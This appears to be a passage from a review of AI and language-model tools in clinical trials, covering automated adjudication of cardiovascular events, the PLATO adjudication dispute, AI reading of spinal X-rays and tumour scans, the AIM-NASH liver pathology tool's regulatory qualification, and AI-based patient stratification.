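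The trial's events committee had medical records as well as the calls, so matching its decisions is a harder test. Fu-LLM matched the committee 99.8% of the time on deaths, but only 53.2% of the time on the trial's main endpoint, invasive coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries). People who had listened to the calls did little better, at 56.4%. Callers had asked about "surgery" because participants might not know the medical term, and in 31% of the calls the subject never came up, so a better model couldn't get the information from them.

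Shi and colleagues also tested whether a commercial model stays the same over time. In September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, they gave GPT-4 the calls from one hospital.

| GPT-4 tested in | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Agreement was almost the same at the first and last dates, but the kind of error changed. In 2023 GPT-4's errors were mostly reports of events that hadn't happened, and by 2025 they were mostly missed events. A trial that relied on it throughout would have had three different error rates with no change to the protocol, and a check of agreement alone could have missed the change. This is a practical reason to use a locked model.

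*Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) had the weakest results. Its two-stage system, tested on trial data from the drug company Eli Lilly, decides only whether a death was cardiovascular. A language model first extracts diagnoses, procedures, drugs and dates from hospital notes. GPT-4 then works through the possible causes of death one by one before deciding. The first stage found 71% of the relevant events in the notes, and the final decision matched the experts in 68% of cases, or 65% with Llama 3, an open model. Auto-MACE reached 86% on deaths, but in a different trial and with the committee's own dossiers.

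The two-stage system's explanations were more convincing than its decisions. The researchers had another language model grade the explanations for 100 patients. It passed 98% for logical consistency and 96% for following the committee's guidelines, but only 31% for getting the timeline right. Timing matters because the cause assigned to a death can depend on how long after a heart attack it occurred. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasoning is consistent would approve many wrong decisions.

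### Sending the uncertain events to people

Having AI judge most events and people judge the ones it is least certain about looks like the most promising arrangement so far. In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) trained ADAPT-CEC on one trial, ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, and moved it to another, EUCLID, after showing it just 20 suspected events for each endpoint. Working alone, the system correctly identified 86.4% of the endpoints that human adjudicators had counted. When people judged the 30% of events it was least certain about, that rose to 95.6%. GPT-4 alone identified 76.3%. All three approaches were right about more than 99% of non-endpoints.

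How many cases people need to review can depend heavily on how a system's confidence is measured. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, studied a different task, identifying from records when patients with the blood cancer multiple myeloma had moved from one line of treatment to the next. In simulations on 136 patients, reviewers had to check 81.9% of cases to bring the remaining error down to 5% if they picked patients at random, 62.2% if they used the model's self-reported confidence, and 44.6% if they used a method that draws on clinicians' decisions to work out where the model is unreliable.

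The random figure implies that the unaided model was wrong for roughly 28% of patients. Asking the model for its confidence helped, but reviewers would still have had to read most of the records.

| Test | Share sent to people | AI alone | With human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-NLP on DELIVER | 16% | 83% agreement | 91% agreement |
| Auto-MACE on PARADISE-MI | 41% | 81% agreement | about 95% agreement (calculated) |
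| ADAPT-CEC on EUCLID | 30% | 86.4% of endpoints found | 95.6% of endpoints found |
| Oni and colleagues, myeloma treatment | 44.6% | about 72% correct (calculated) | 95% correct |

The figures in the last column are probably optimistic. They treat the original human decision in a finished trial as the reviewer's decision and count it as correct, but a reviewer in a running trial could make a new mistake or follow the AI's. Physicians may also save less time than the drop in the number of events they review would imply, because the uncertain events left to them probably take the longest.

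SCOUT, a randomised crossover trial listed in the European Society of Cardiology's congress programme as *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about diagnosis. Diagnosing a patient differs from applying a protocol's definition to a closed file, but the result makes it more plausible that partial review can work for endpoints. Vemulapalli and colleagues still call for prospective studies, in which the AI would judge events as they happen.

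### How old the models are

The models in these tests are much less capable than those of late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and o1-mini from 2024, and the newest general model that Shi and colleagues tried is from February 2025. Even ADAPT-CEC, which appeared in March 2026, used GPT-4 as its comparison. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to what a current model could do.

Newer models would probably do better on long records and laboratory values. Sivarajkumar and colleagues couldn't use the simplest design, which is to give a model all the notes at once, because some notes were too long for most models at the time. That limit matters much less now. But some records will still lack information, and newer models can't get far above the 94% agreement among INVESTED's reviewers if physicians reasonably differ on the remaining cases.

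New definitions of heart attack came out at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026, pharmaphorum reported in *ESC26* (2026), and they recognise that heart attacks have different causes. The systems described here were tested against older definitions. ADAPT-CEC can adjust after 20 examples, which could help it apply the new definitions, although a committee would have to judge those examples first.

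### What a matching hazard ratio can hide

The most persuasive finding for automated adjudication is that the AI's hazard ratio nearly matches the committee's, though this is weaker evidence than it seems. The American College of Cardiology's *AI and The Changing Landscape of Clinical Trials* (2026) describes automated adjudication as perhaps one of the most impactful current uses of AI in cardiovascular trials.

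In EUCLID, GPT-4 missed nearly a quarter of the endpoints, yet its hazard ratio was 1.06, close to the human adjudicators' 1.02. Misses spread evenly across the treatment groups cancel out of the ratio, but they reduce precision. GPT-4's confidence interval was about 16% wider than the adjudicators', roughly as if the trial had recorded a quarter fewer events.

EUCLID also found no difference between its treatments, so false calls spread evenly between the arms would have left the ratio near 1, and only errors that favoured one arm could have moved it much. ADAPT-CEC gave a ratio of 0.98 and GPT-4 gave 1.06, a gap of about 8% from the same trial. The gap didn't change EUCLID's conclusion, but one that size could change the conclusion of a trial whose result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

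DELIVER is a better test because dapagliflozin worked, so false calls by the AI should have made the drug look less effective, but they didn't. The AI's errors may have been mostly missed events, or the extra events it counted may have been real heart failure that the committee wrongly rejected for lack of documentation.

Chance can also hide a bias. In PARADISE-MI, the committee's confidence interval implies roughly 640 endpoint events, and Auto-MACE disagreed with the committee on about 250 suspected events. If those disagreements were split between the arms at random, they would typically shift the hazard ratio by about 3% to 5%, depending on how many of them changed whether a patient had an endpoint. The actual shift was about 1%. An AI whose bias shifted the hazard ratio by 5% in favour of one drug could produce that result by chance.

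Comparing the AI's errors in each arm directly is more informative. Shi and colleagues found agreement of 93.4% in the arm that had the scan alone and 93.9% in the arm that also had the blood-flow software, a gap that chance could easily explain. On the medication question, however, treatment group was associated with whether Fu-LLM agreed with the staff (adjusted odds ratio 2.8). They tested many possible factors, so this may be a coincidence, and medication use wasn't an endpoint. Still, overall agreement can be similar across arms even when the errors on a single question are not.

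### When the committee is in dispute

All these tests assume the committee is correct, but people can doubt a committee's decisions, as they did in the long argument about PLATO, a trial of the heart drug ticagrelor.

PLATO compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel, an older drug that also prevents clots, in 18,624 people with a heart attack or unstable angina. Within a year, 9.8% of the ticagrelor group and 11.7% of the clopidogrel group had a heart attack or stroke or died of vascular causes, a hazard ratio of 0.84. According to Serebruany and colleagues, who cite FDA reviews, the ratio was 0.92 and not statistically significant when based only on the events that hospitals reported.

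They counted 211 disagreements between the committee and the hospitals among the 1,878 events in the main endpoint. The committee's decision favoured ticagrelor in 139 of them and clopidogrel in 72. They put the odds of such a split arising by chance at one in 485 trillion, which is far too extreme. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 200,000 trials, which is still hard to attribute to chance.

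In *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, an investigation for The BMJ, Doshi (2024) used FDA records to confirm some of the critics' numbers. Hospitals had reported heart attacks in 504 people on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel. After adjudication, the figures were 504 and 593. Doshi also found that the committee's members never resolved major disagreements about 20 deaths, 17 of them in the clopidogrel arm.

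*Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*, a paper on the trial's own adjudication, counts all heart attacks, including those that didn't contribute to the main endpoint, and its figures are less lopsided. The committee raised the total from 580 to 610 on ticagrelor and from 618 to 689 on clopidogrel. It had also searched blood-test results for heart attacks that hospitals hadn't reported. If ticagrelor prevents heart attacks, such a search should find more of them on clopidogrel, but at the paper's hazard ratio of 0.84, the 101 extra heart attacks should have split about 46 to 55, and the actual split was 30 to 71. The drug's effect was statistically significant with the committee's count and just short of significance with the hospitals' count.

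The trial's leaders reject the accusations. The US Department of Justice investigated PLATO and closed the case in August 2014. The trial's leaders wrote that this decision "should remove any remaining doubts about the reliability of the trial results", in a reply posted under The BMJ's *US lawyers investigate trial that secured license for AstraZeneca's antiplatelet drug* (2013). Doshi recounts that they had also accused their critics of cherry-picking and of ignoring basic statistics. They didn't answer his questions in 2024. Two Swedish health economists did respond to his article, and Uppsala University's *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor* (2025) states their position in its title. How well the drug works in practice is a separate question from whether the committee counted fairly.

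Both sides have potential conflicts of interest. Serebruany brought a whistleblower lawsuit against AstraZeneca, the drug's maker, and his co-author Thomas Marciniak had recommended against approving the drug when he was an FDA reviewer. The trial's leaders had institutional grants from AstraZeneca.

The critics' case for bias is incomplete. Serebruany and colleagues concede that they have no proof the committee knew which drug each patient was taking. They also accept that adjudication can't explain why fewer people on ticagrelor died of any cause (4.5% against 5.9%), an outcome that requires no judgement about causes. Doshi questions the death records as well, noting that the published total left out 45 deaths discovered after patients had withdrawn consent. Hospitals' and adjudicators' results don't usually differ as much as they did in PLATO, but the trial's result clearly depended on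 which of them counted the events.

Agreement rates can be high even when the trial's result changes. In PLATO, the hospitals and the committee agreed on about 89% of the events in the main endpoint, but the disagreement on the other 11% accompanied a change in the hazard ratio from 0.92 to 0.84. HF-NLP agreed with its committee on 83% of events and Auto-MACE on 81%, though the comparison with PLATO is rough because these two figures cover all suspected events.

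An AI that learns from a committee's decisions will also learn any bias in them, and will score well for repeating it when tested against those decisions. It may also fail to detect bias in the records themselves. Serebruany and colleagues suggest that PLATO's committee might have received thorough records for clopidogrel events and incomplete ones for ticagrelor events. They have no evidence of this, but such records would have misled an AI as well as the committee. To find out which is right when an AI and a committee disagree, a trial would need other physicians to judge those events in both arms from the full hospital records, without knowing the treatment or either earlier decision. These physicians would also need to judge some of the events on which the AI and the committee agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

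## AI re-reading scans, X-rays and biopsies from finished trials

Using AI to re-read X-rays or biopsy slides avoids some of the problems that hospital records cause, such as missing blood results and mistranslated notes. Many trials also have two or more people read each image, so researchers know how often readers disagree and can work out what would have happened if an AI had replaced one of them.

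### Spinal X-rays and deliberately bad models

Most studies measure how good an AI is, but *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2025) also examines what happens to a trial when the AI is terrible. The researchers work for Novartis and used X-rays from two finished trials of its drug secukinumab for axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease that can gradually fuse the spine. In the first trial, MEASURE I, radiologists had scored 24 corners of the vertebrae in each patient's neck and lower back, each from 0 (normal) to 3 (bone bridging the gap to the next vertebra), for a total of 0 to 72. The endpoint was the rise in that total over two years.

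The AI first finds and labels each vertebra, then grades its corners. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the four grades, was 65%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a model that graded every corner 0 (normal) would be right 81% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 25%.

Chen and colleagues simulated three ways of reading the same X-rays. In the usual method, two people read every patient's images, and any disagreement between their totals goes to arbitration. In the second, the AI replaces one of the two people as an independent reader. The third uses the AI as a supporting reader to decide whether a second person is needed. In the last column below, each arbitration counts as one extra reading.

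| Arrangement | Patients needing a second human reader | Patients needing arbitration | Human readings per 100 patients (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 100% | 48.9% | 249 |
| AI as independent reader | 0% | 59.8% | 160 |
| AI as supporting reader | 59.8% | 39.2% | 199 |

The independent reader saves 36% of readings, compared with 20% for the supporting reader. But arbitration often needs a more senior person or a repeat of the first readings. Once arbitration costs about three times as much as an ordinary reading, the supporting reader is cheaper.

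Those savings may not carry over to a real trial. MEASURE I sent only the 5% of cases with the largest gaps between readers to adjudication, or about 205 readings per 100 patients instead of 249. Counting only larger gaps as disagreements would also reduce second readings in the AI arrangements, so it is unclear how much of the saving would remain.

With the trained model, patients' average score was about the same in all three arrangements (10.01, 10.09 and 9.81). Chen and colleagues then replaced it with a model that gave each corner a random score from 0 to 3. When this model was used as an independent reader, the average rose to 18.90.

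Random scores from the AI average 1.5 per corner, or 36 for the whole spine. If the radiologist and the arbitrator each give about 10, the average of the three scores is 18.7. Arbitration can't correct the error because the AI's 36 stays in the average.

A second bad model scored every corner 0. Its results as an independent reader were much closer to the human ones, mostly because so many corners are normal. That agreement is a poor reason to trust the model, since the same averaging would give a patient whose true score was 30 a score of 20.

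### Why a bad supporting reader does little damage

If a patient's true score is 10, the first radiologist might give 10 and the random model 36. Because these scores are so far apart, a second radiologist reads the X-rays and gives 11. The trial discards the 36 and uses the two human scores, with an arbitrator if they are too far apart. The random model's score is far from the first radiologist's for almost every patient, so almost every patient gets two human readings. Chen and colleagues found that this returns the trial to its usual arrangement at its usual cost.

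A model that agrees too easily is more dangerous, because agreement cancels the second reading. If the first radiologist misses early damage and scores 0, the all-zero model agrees and no second radiologist reads the X-ray. As long as the first radiologist doesn't see the AI's score, individual scores can be no worse than those from a trial with one human reader per patient, which is what happens if the AI agrees with everything. The simulation used scores that radiologists had already recorded during the trials, so it couldn't be used to test whether seeing the AI's score would have changed theirs.

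The percentages in the table give a rough idea of how much checking the trial loses. Two human readers disagreed on 48.9% of patients, but with the AI as supporting reader, only 39.2% went to arbitration. If the simulation used the same pair of radiologists throughout, the missing 9.8% are patients on whom the AI agreed with the first radiologist but the second radiologist would have disagreed. They make up about a quarter of the patients who got only one human reading. These disagreements must have been small or have largely cancelled out, because the average score barely changed.

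The errors won't always cancel. An AI that tends to score high will flag a radiologist's low scores more often than the high ones, so second readers will mainly correct scores that were too low. If a drug changes how the images look, the AI's scores might also match the radiologists' more often in one arm, and that arm would get fewer second readings. The radiologists' own errors limit the size of either bias, but it would still be worth reporting how many second readings each arm received.

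### The same model in a different population

The second trial, PREVENT, enrolled people with a milder form of the disease. More than 90% of them had a spinal score of zero. Chen and colleagues used the model they had trained on MEASURE I and compared average worsening over two years.

| Who read the X-rays | MEASURE I, drug | MEASURE I, control | PREVENT, drug | PREVENT, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
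| Original trial | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Two human readers (simulated) | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| AI as independent reader | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| AI as supporting reader | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

In MEASURE I, the independent reader slightly overstated the scores at both the start and the two-year visit, so most of the error disappeared when the researchers subtracted one from the other. The error didn't disappear in PREVENT, where the independent reader raised the average starting score from about 0.8 to more than 1.1 and made the control group appear to improve while the treated group got worse. Individual changes were also about three times as spread out as with two human readers. With that much variation, a trial would need roughly nine times as many participants to detect the same difference. The supporting reader's results stayed close to the human readers'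 results.

However, neither trial showed a significant difference between its arms on this endpoint, so the study did not test whether an AI arrangement preserves a real treatment effect. A difference was unlikely in MEASURE I because the control group switched to secukinumab after 16 or 24 weeks, so both groups took it for most of the two years. Chen and colleagues also report results by arm only for the trained model, not for the two bad ones. The case for the supporting reader depends more on the reasoning behind the arrangement than on these two trials.

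### How often radiologists disagree about tumours

Cancer trials often need a third radiologist to settle disagreements between the two central readers. Pooled across published comparisons, agreement between RECIST readers has a kappa of about 0.66, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. If chance alone gave 40% agreement, readers would choose the same category about 80% of the time. Pavlechko, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-site development of automated lesion classification for comprehensive tumor burden assessment*, put disagreement higher, at more than 30%, but they mention the figure as background to their own AI method. Both figures could be true, since a participant has several scans and readers can disagree on any of them.

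Two radiologists can disagree even when both measure perfectly. Suppose a patient has three liver tumours of 40, 30 and 20 mm, and RECIST allows only two target lesions per organ. The first radiologist picks the two largest. The second finds the edge of the 40 mm tumour too blurred to measure reliably and picks the 30 and 20 mm tumours. At the next scan the 20 mm tumour has grown to 32 mm and the others haven't changed. The first radiologist's sum is still 70 mm, so the disease is stable unless she judges that the unmeasured tumour has unmistakably worsened. The second radiologist's sum has risen from 50 to 62 mm, or 24%, which is progression.

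Software can apply the same selection rule every time, which should remove some of this disagreement, although the rule may differ between companies. Andrews and colleagues reviewed the field in a white paper for the US advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, but did not test any tools. They say it is unknown how closely such tools agree when measuring tumours under RECIST. They regard finding, choosing and outlining the right tumours as one of the hardest parts for software, especially in the abdomen and pelvis, where a tumour can look much like the tissue around it.

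Friends of Cancer Research is now running that test in its *ai.RECIST Project*. Tool developers receive the same images from a clinical trial and return measurements agreed in advance. The project will compare the tools with one another and with human readers. It had posted no results by late November 2026. According to AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service, the project builds on an earlier one that compared AI tools for assessing HER2, a protein used to guide breast cancer treatment. Those tools looked promising but varied markedly in some areas, so there is good reason to expect the ai.RECIST tools to vary too.

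Until there are results, the white paper advises introducing AI in stages. The AI would first find and track tumours for a radiologist to check. Later it could replace one of the two central readers, once the field has agreed on the performance required for that role. This would make the AI an independent reader, which may conflict less with the findings of Chen and colleagues than it appears to. Their spinal scores were averages, whereas cancer trials ask a third radiologist to resolve disagreements about categories. If the third radiologist can reject the AI's reading, a bad reading won't stay in the result as the random 36 did. A trial's rule for combining scores may therefore matter as much as what it calls the AI's role.

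### New tumours and misleading swelling

A new tumour counts as progression on its own, but software that only remeasures the tumours marked on the first scan will miss it. Software that searches the whole scan can find new tumours, but it may also mistake a harmless cyst or a patch of inflammation for one. That single mistake would count as progression even if every measurement were accurate, and it could end a patient's treatment. Testing how closely a tool's diameters match a radiologist's does not detect this error.

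Swelling caused by immunotherapy is harder still to assess, because the tumour really is larger on the scan. An AI and a radiologist can both measure it accurately and wrongly call it progression. A later scan usually settles the question. iRECIST, a version of the rules for immunotherapy, requires that confirmation, but Andrews and colleagues note that trials meant to support a drug's approval haven't used iRECIST as a formal endpoint. They list the problem of excluding patients with such swelling among their open questions.

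Finished trials can help mainly where a participant stayed on treatment, because researchers can then check the AI's call against her later scans.

Andrews and colleagues also want to move beyond RECIST. They argue that following five tumours at most treats the average tumour as the one that matters, when a patient's survival depends on the most aggressive one. AI could measure the volume of nearly every tumour in the body, which would take a radiologist far too long. They accept that nobody has yet established whether the extra detail predicts survival better. To find out, they propose pooling scans from many finished trials, including failed ones, because using only successful trials would make the new measure look better than it is. Companies may not want outsiders to re-judge their results, so the white paper suggests removing names or grouping the trials by type of drug.

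### AIM-NASH and liver biopsies

Regulators have gone furthest with a tool for MASH (formerly called NASH), a liver disease in which fat builds up and causes inflammation and scarring. Trials usually measure it by biopsy. On one stained slide, a pathologist grades fat and inflammation from 0 to 3 and ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2. On a second slide, the pathologist stages fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 to 4. These scores determine who can join a trial and often whether the drug has worked. A common endpoint is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage with no worsening of the other features.

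Human readings are a weak standard because pathologists often disagree about the same slide. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports that pairs of pathologists working without AI chose the same grade 70% of the time for fat, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation.

AIM-NASH, which its developer PathAI now calls AIM-MASH, scores a slide in two steps. The first set of neural networks, trained on 116,346 markings by 76 pathologists, labels every pixel as fat, inflammation, ballooned cells, scar tissue or something else. A second set, trained on slides scored by ten pathologists, turns the resulting map into the four scores. During training, it also estimated how far each of the ten tended to score high or low, and it leaves those tendencies out when it scores a new slide.

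The main validation used 1,501 biopsy cases from three finished trials. Panels of two expert pathologists set the reference scores, with a third to break ties. The figures below are weighted kappas, which penalise a two-point disagreement more than a one-point one.

| Agreement with the expert panel | Pathologist without AI | AIM-NASH alone | AIM-NASH with one pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
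| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

AIM-NASH is clearly better than a single pathologist at assessing the two features people find hardest, and about equal on the other two. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also reports that pathologists using the tool were better at judging whether the disease had resolved.

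A single pathologist is a weak comparison for AIM-NASH, though, because the tool is meant to replace a panel. EMA raised this point, and PathAI responded by combining the unaided pathologists' scores into a second panel. Pathologists using AIM-NASH agreed with the reference slightly less than that panel did, but within the margin of 0.1 that PathAI had set. In practice, one pathologist using the tool can nearly match the quality of a panel.

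### What the pathologist's approval adds

The pathologist's review hardly changed the accuracy, as the last two columns of the table show. The acceptance rule probably explains much of this. In the workflow EMA describes, the pathologist first checks that the sample is usable, then looks at the AI's four scores. She accepts a score if it is within one point of her own opinion. If it differs by two points, she rejects it and a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final. The first pathologist can also reject a score because of a poor sample or signs of another disease.

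In the validation, pathologists differed from the AI by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and the AI's score stood in those cases. They differed by two points in fewer than 2% of cases.

If a trial's endpoint is an improvement of one fibrosis stage, a one-stage error on either biopsy can create a false response or hide a real one. Suppose a faulty version of AIM-NASH scored fibrosis one stage too high on every slide where that was possible. Pathologists following the rule would accept almost all of those scores. The trial would then enroll the wrong people, although the error in measured improvement would cancel out for many participants because both of their biopsies would be scored one stage too high.

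A reasonable argument for the rule is that pathologists often differ from each other by a point, so letting them overrule the AI by a point would bring back the inconsistency the tool is supposed to remove. The rule replaces many individual errors with one consistent set of errors. That looks worthwhile for inflammation and ballooning, where the AI is more accurate than a single pathologist, but doubtful for fibrosis, where it isn't. Under the rule, AIM-NASH's score is the trial's result unless somebody rejects it, so AIM-NASH is not a supporting reader in the sense that Chen and colleagues use.

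High agreement between pathologists who use AIM-NASH is weak evidence of accuracy, because two people who accept the same AI score will always agree. On 79 slides that several pathologists reviewed with the tool, their kappas ranged from 0.91 to 1, compared with −0.05 to 0.74 for pathologists reading without it.

### Where AIM-NASH is weaker

AIM-NASH gave the same scores all five times it was run on the same digital image. When technicians rescanned the slides on the same machine on different days, 93% to 96% of the scores matched. Across three sites with different machines and operators, 85% to 91% matched. Pairs of pathologists agree far less often than that, but some of the change in scores between a participant's first and last biopsy could still come from the scanner.

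Using the tool also tends to let more people into trials. Many MASH trials recruit people with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis. Pathologists using AIM-NASH correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the people at those stages than unaided pathologists did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the people at other stages.

The tool was tested least on mild disease. Fewer than 1% of the validation cases had no fibrosis, and fewer than 1% had no inflammation. MASH trials rarely enrol such people, so this may not matter at the first biopsy, but it matters more at the last one because an effective drug should move participants towards those scores. PathAI has told EMA that it will collect more mild cases and track how often pathologists differ from the tool by one point and by two. The one-point rate deserves the most attention, because a sudden rise could reveal the kind of error that the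 acceptance rule allows.

### Finished liver trials, scored again

PathAI also ran AIM-NASH on biopsies from finished drug trials, this time with no pathologist reviewing the scores. Some of these drugs worked, so the biopsies can be used to test whether the AI detects a real drug effect, which the spinal X-rays couldn't. The figures below come from a mid-stage trial of resmetirom.

| Who scored the biopsies | Activity score improved by 2 points or more: drug, placebo | Disease resolved without more scarring: drug, placebo |
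|---|---|---|
| AIM-NASH | 41%, 19% | 26%, 7% |
| Trial's central pathologist | 56%, 26% | 25%, 6% |
| Second pathologist | 42%, 19% | 21%, 3% |

All three found a significant benefit on both measures. On the first measure, AIM-NASH was closer to the second pathologist than the two pathologists were to each other. In the later and larger resmetirom trial, AIM-NASH found somewhat lower response rates than the pathologists did in both the drug and placebo groups, and it again found that the drug worked. The EMA could not tell how PathAI had selected the biopsies for that comparison, which covered about 780 of the 966 participants.

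The results of other trials changed more. In FALCON 1, a trial of pegbelfermin, AIM-NASH found a statistically significant effect where the pathologists had found none. In a trial of semaglutide, it showed a clearer increase in benefit with dose, but also made the lower doses look less effective. In a second semaglutide trial, in people with cirrhosis, it gave lower response rates for fat, inflammation and ballooning in both groups and left the negative finding on fibrosis unchanged.

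EMA was reassured that the changes went in both directions, and saw no sign of systematic bias. That is some reassurance about the tool in general, but a tool can favour one drug and disfavour another, and the two errors can cancel out in the average. In FALCON 1, AIM-NASH may have detected a real effect that inconsistent readings by pathologists had obscured, or it may have responded to a change the drug causes in the tissue's appearance. As with the disputed decisions in PLATO, finding out would require a new blinded reading of slides from both arms.

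The tool can also give scores between the grades. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* applied these to ATLAS, another finished trial, and found that fibrosis had improved more among responders on the study treatment than among responders on placebo. Finer scores might detect effects that the grades miss. But comparing only responders loses the protection of randomisation, because the responders in the two groups may have differed from the start.

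### What the two qualifications allow

EMA's medicines committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025, and PathAI (2025) announced it on 20 March. Qualification means the committee can accept evidence produced with the tool in later drug applications, within a stated context of use. Mid-stage and late-stage MASH trials may use AIM-NASH to select participants and measure endpoints, with one central pathologist who accepts or rejects each of the four scores. Trials must scan the slides with an Aperio AT2 scanner. EMA also advises drug companies to check whether the drug's effect differs between the AI's scores and the human scores on slides where the pathologist rejected the AI's score.

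The FDA then qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025, calling it the agency's first qualified AI drug development tool (FDA, 2025). Its conditions are similar. Pathologists must look at the whole slide as well as the AI's output before accepting or rejecting the scores, and they remain fully responsible for the final interpretation. The FDA based its decision on studies in which pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

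Both agencies therefore rely on the pathologist to catch the AI's mistakes. But the workflow in EMA's opinion has no step for her to record her own scores before seeing the AI's, and she is instructed to accept a score that she thinks is one point wrong. She can catch bad samples, other diseases and gross errors, but many of these trials depend on one-stage changes, and it is mostly the AI that determines whether those are recorded.

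The European qualification covers only the locked version of AIM-NASH. Major changes may require a new qualification, and a company that uses the tool in a trial has to document even minor ones when it applies for approval of its drug. Locking the version keeps the first and last biopsies comparable, but it also keeps trials on the model that PathAI submitted in June 2023, even if a newer one is better.

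## AI sorting patients into groups in trials

AIM-NASH's fibrosis score at the first biopsy helps decide who can join a liver trial, before there is any drug effect to measure. Some AI models are used only for sorting. They predict how patients will fare, and researchers group the patients by those predictions.

A model can sort patients by a prognostic score, which estimates how quickly their disease will advance, or by a predictive score, which estimates how much a particular treatment will help them. The choice can change which patients are selected, because a patient who is likely to get worse may do so whether or not they take the drug.

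### Balancing, selecting and looking back

Suppose half of the people with a disease have a slow form and half have a fast form. On placebo, 20% of slow patients and 60% of fast patients get worse within a year. A new drug cuts the slow patients' rate to 10% and does not change the fast patients' rate. An AI correctly sorts 80% of patients with each form.

A trial can use the AI's groups to balance its arms. Simple randomisation sometimes puts more fast-progressing patients in one arm by chance, so many trials randomise separately within each group. Everyone still enters the trial, and the average benefit is still 5 percentage points (35% get worse on the drug and 40% on placebo). Sorting mistakes only make the result less precise, so the trial needs more people than it would with perfect sorting.

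Enrichment means choosing who enters the trial. If it enrols only people the AI classes as having the slow form, a fifth of them will really have the fast form, and the measured benefit will be 8 points. The benefit is 10 points for slow patients and 5 points for patients in general, so the 8-point figure is correct only for the people this AI selects. A hospital that selects patients differently should expect a different benefit. The AI's errors also exclude a fifth of the slow patients, whom the drug could have helped.

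| Sorting | Balanced trial of everyone | Trial of "slow" patients only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points, 1,470 people per arm | 5 points, 1,470 people per arm |
| AI, 80% correct | 5 points, 1,350 per arm | 8 points, 440 per arm |
| Perfect | 5 points, 1,150 per arm | 10 points, 200 per arm |

The trials need these numbers of people for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Even an imperfect AI makes the enriched trial much smaller, which explains much of its appeal to drug companies.

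Researchers can also apply the groups after a trial has ended, to look for people who benefited. With this drug, the AI's slow group would show a benefit of 8 points and its fast group 2, which understates the real difference between slow and fast patients. The bigger danger is finding a benefit from a drug that does nothing. If statisticians run independent tests of such a drug in 20 subgroups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit, whether or not the grouping is meaningful.

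A trial may use the same marker in two of these ways. AVANZAR, a lung cancer trial with 1,350 participants, balances its arms partly by TROP2, a protein on tumour cells, according to ApexOnco's *Astra looks to confirm Datroway's turnaround*. TROP2 also defines one of the groups in which researchers will judge the drug, so misreading a tumour matters much more for defining that group than for balancing the arms.

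### The AMARANTH reanalysis

The AMARANTH trial tested lanabecestat in people with early Alzheimer's disease. The drug reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but it didn't slow their mental decline, and the trial stopped about 16 months early. In *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency* (2025), Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues report that the higher dose did help some participants. Their team came from two British universities and AstraZeneca, one of the drug's developers.

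The model was trained on data from 256 people in a separate research study, of whom 100 had stayed stable and 156 counted as declining. It uses amyloid on a brain scan, grey matter density in a region important for memory, and the APOE4 gene variant to learn typical profiles of stable and declining people. A new patient's score measures how far the patient is from the stable profile in the direction of the declining one. Cut-offs then sort patients into stable, slowly declining and rapidly declining groups.

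The researchers then scored AMARANTH's participants using only measurements from before treatment, which put 1,354 people in the slow and rapid groups. Later events therefore couldn't influence who went into which group, and each group still contained people randomised to the drug and to placebo. The researchers fixed the model before using it to analyse the trial's outcomes, but they may not have chosen their comparisons by then. The trial's overall results were already public, and Vaghari and colleagues mention no analysis plan registered in advance.

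Over two years, slow progressors who took the higher dose worsened 46% less on the CDR-SOB, a rating of memory and daily functioning, than those who took placebo. If the drug had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). Rapid progressors did no better on the drug than on placebo, and the lower dose helped neither group.

There are several reasons for doubt. On the ADAS-Cog13, the cognitive test that was the trial's primary outcome, the slow group's decline was 39% smaller on the higher dose, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.37). Two groups, two doses and two tests allow eight comparisons. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would be an 18% chance of at least one significant result in its favour. The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is somewhat lower. However, a broader analysis found that the drug's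 effect on the CDR-SOB differed between the groups. The main finding also rests on few people, because many participants had no two-year score when the trial stopped. The published effect size and test statistic imply only about 46 per arm.

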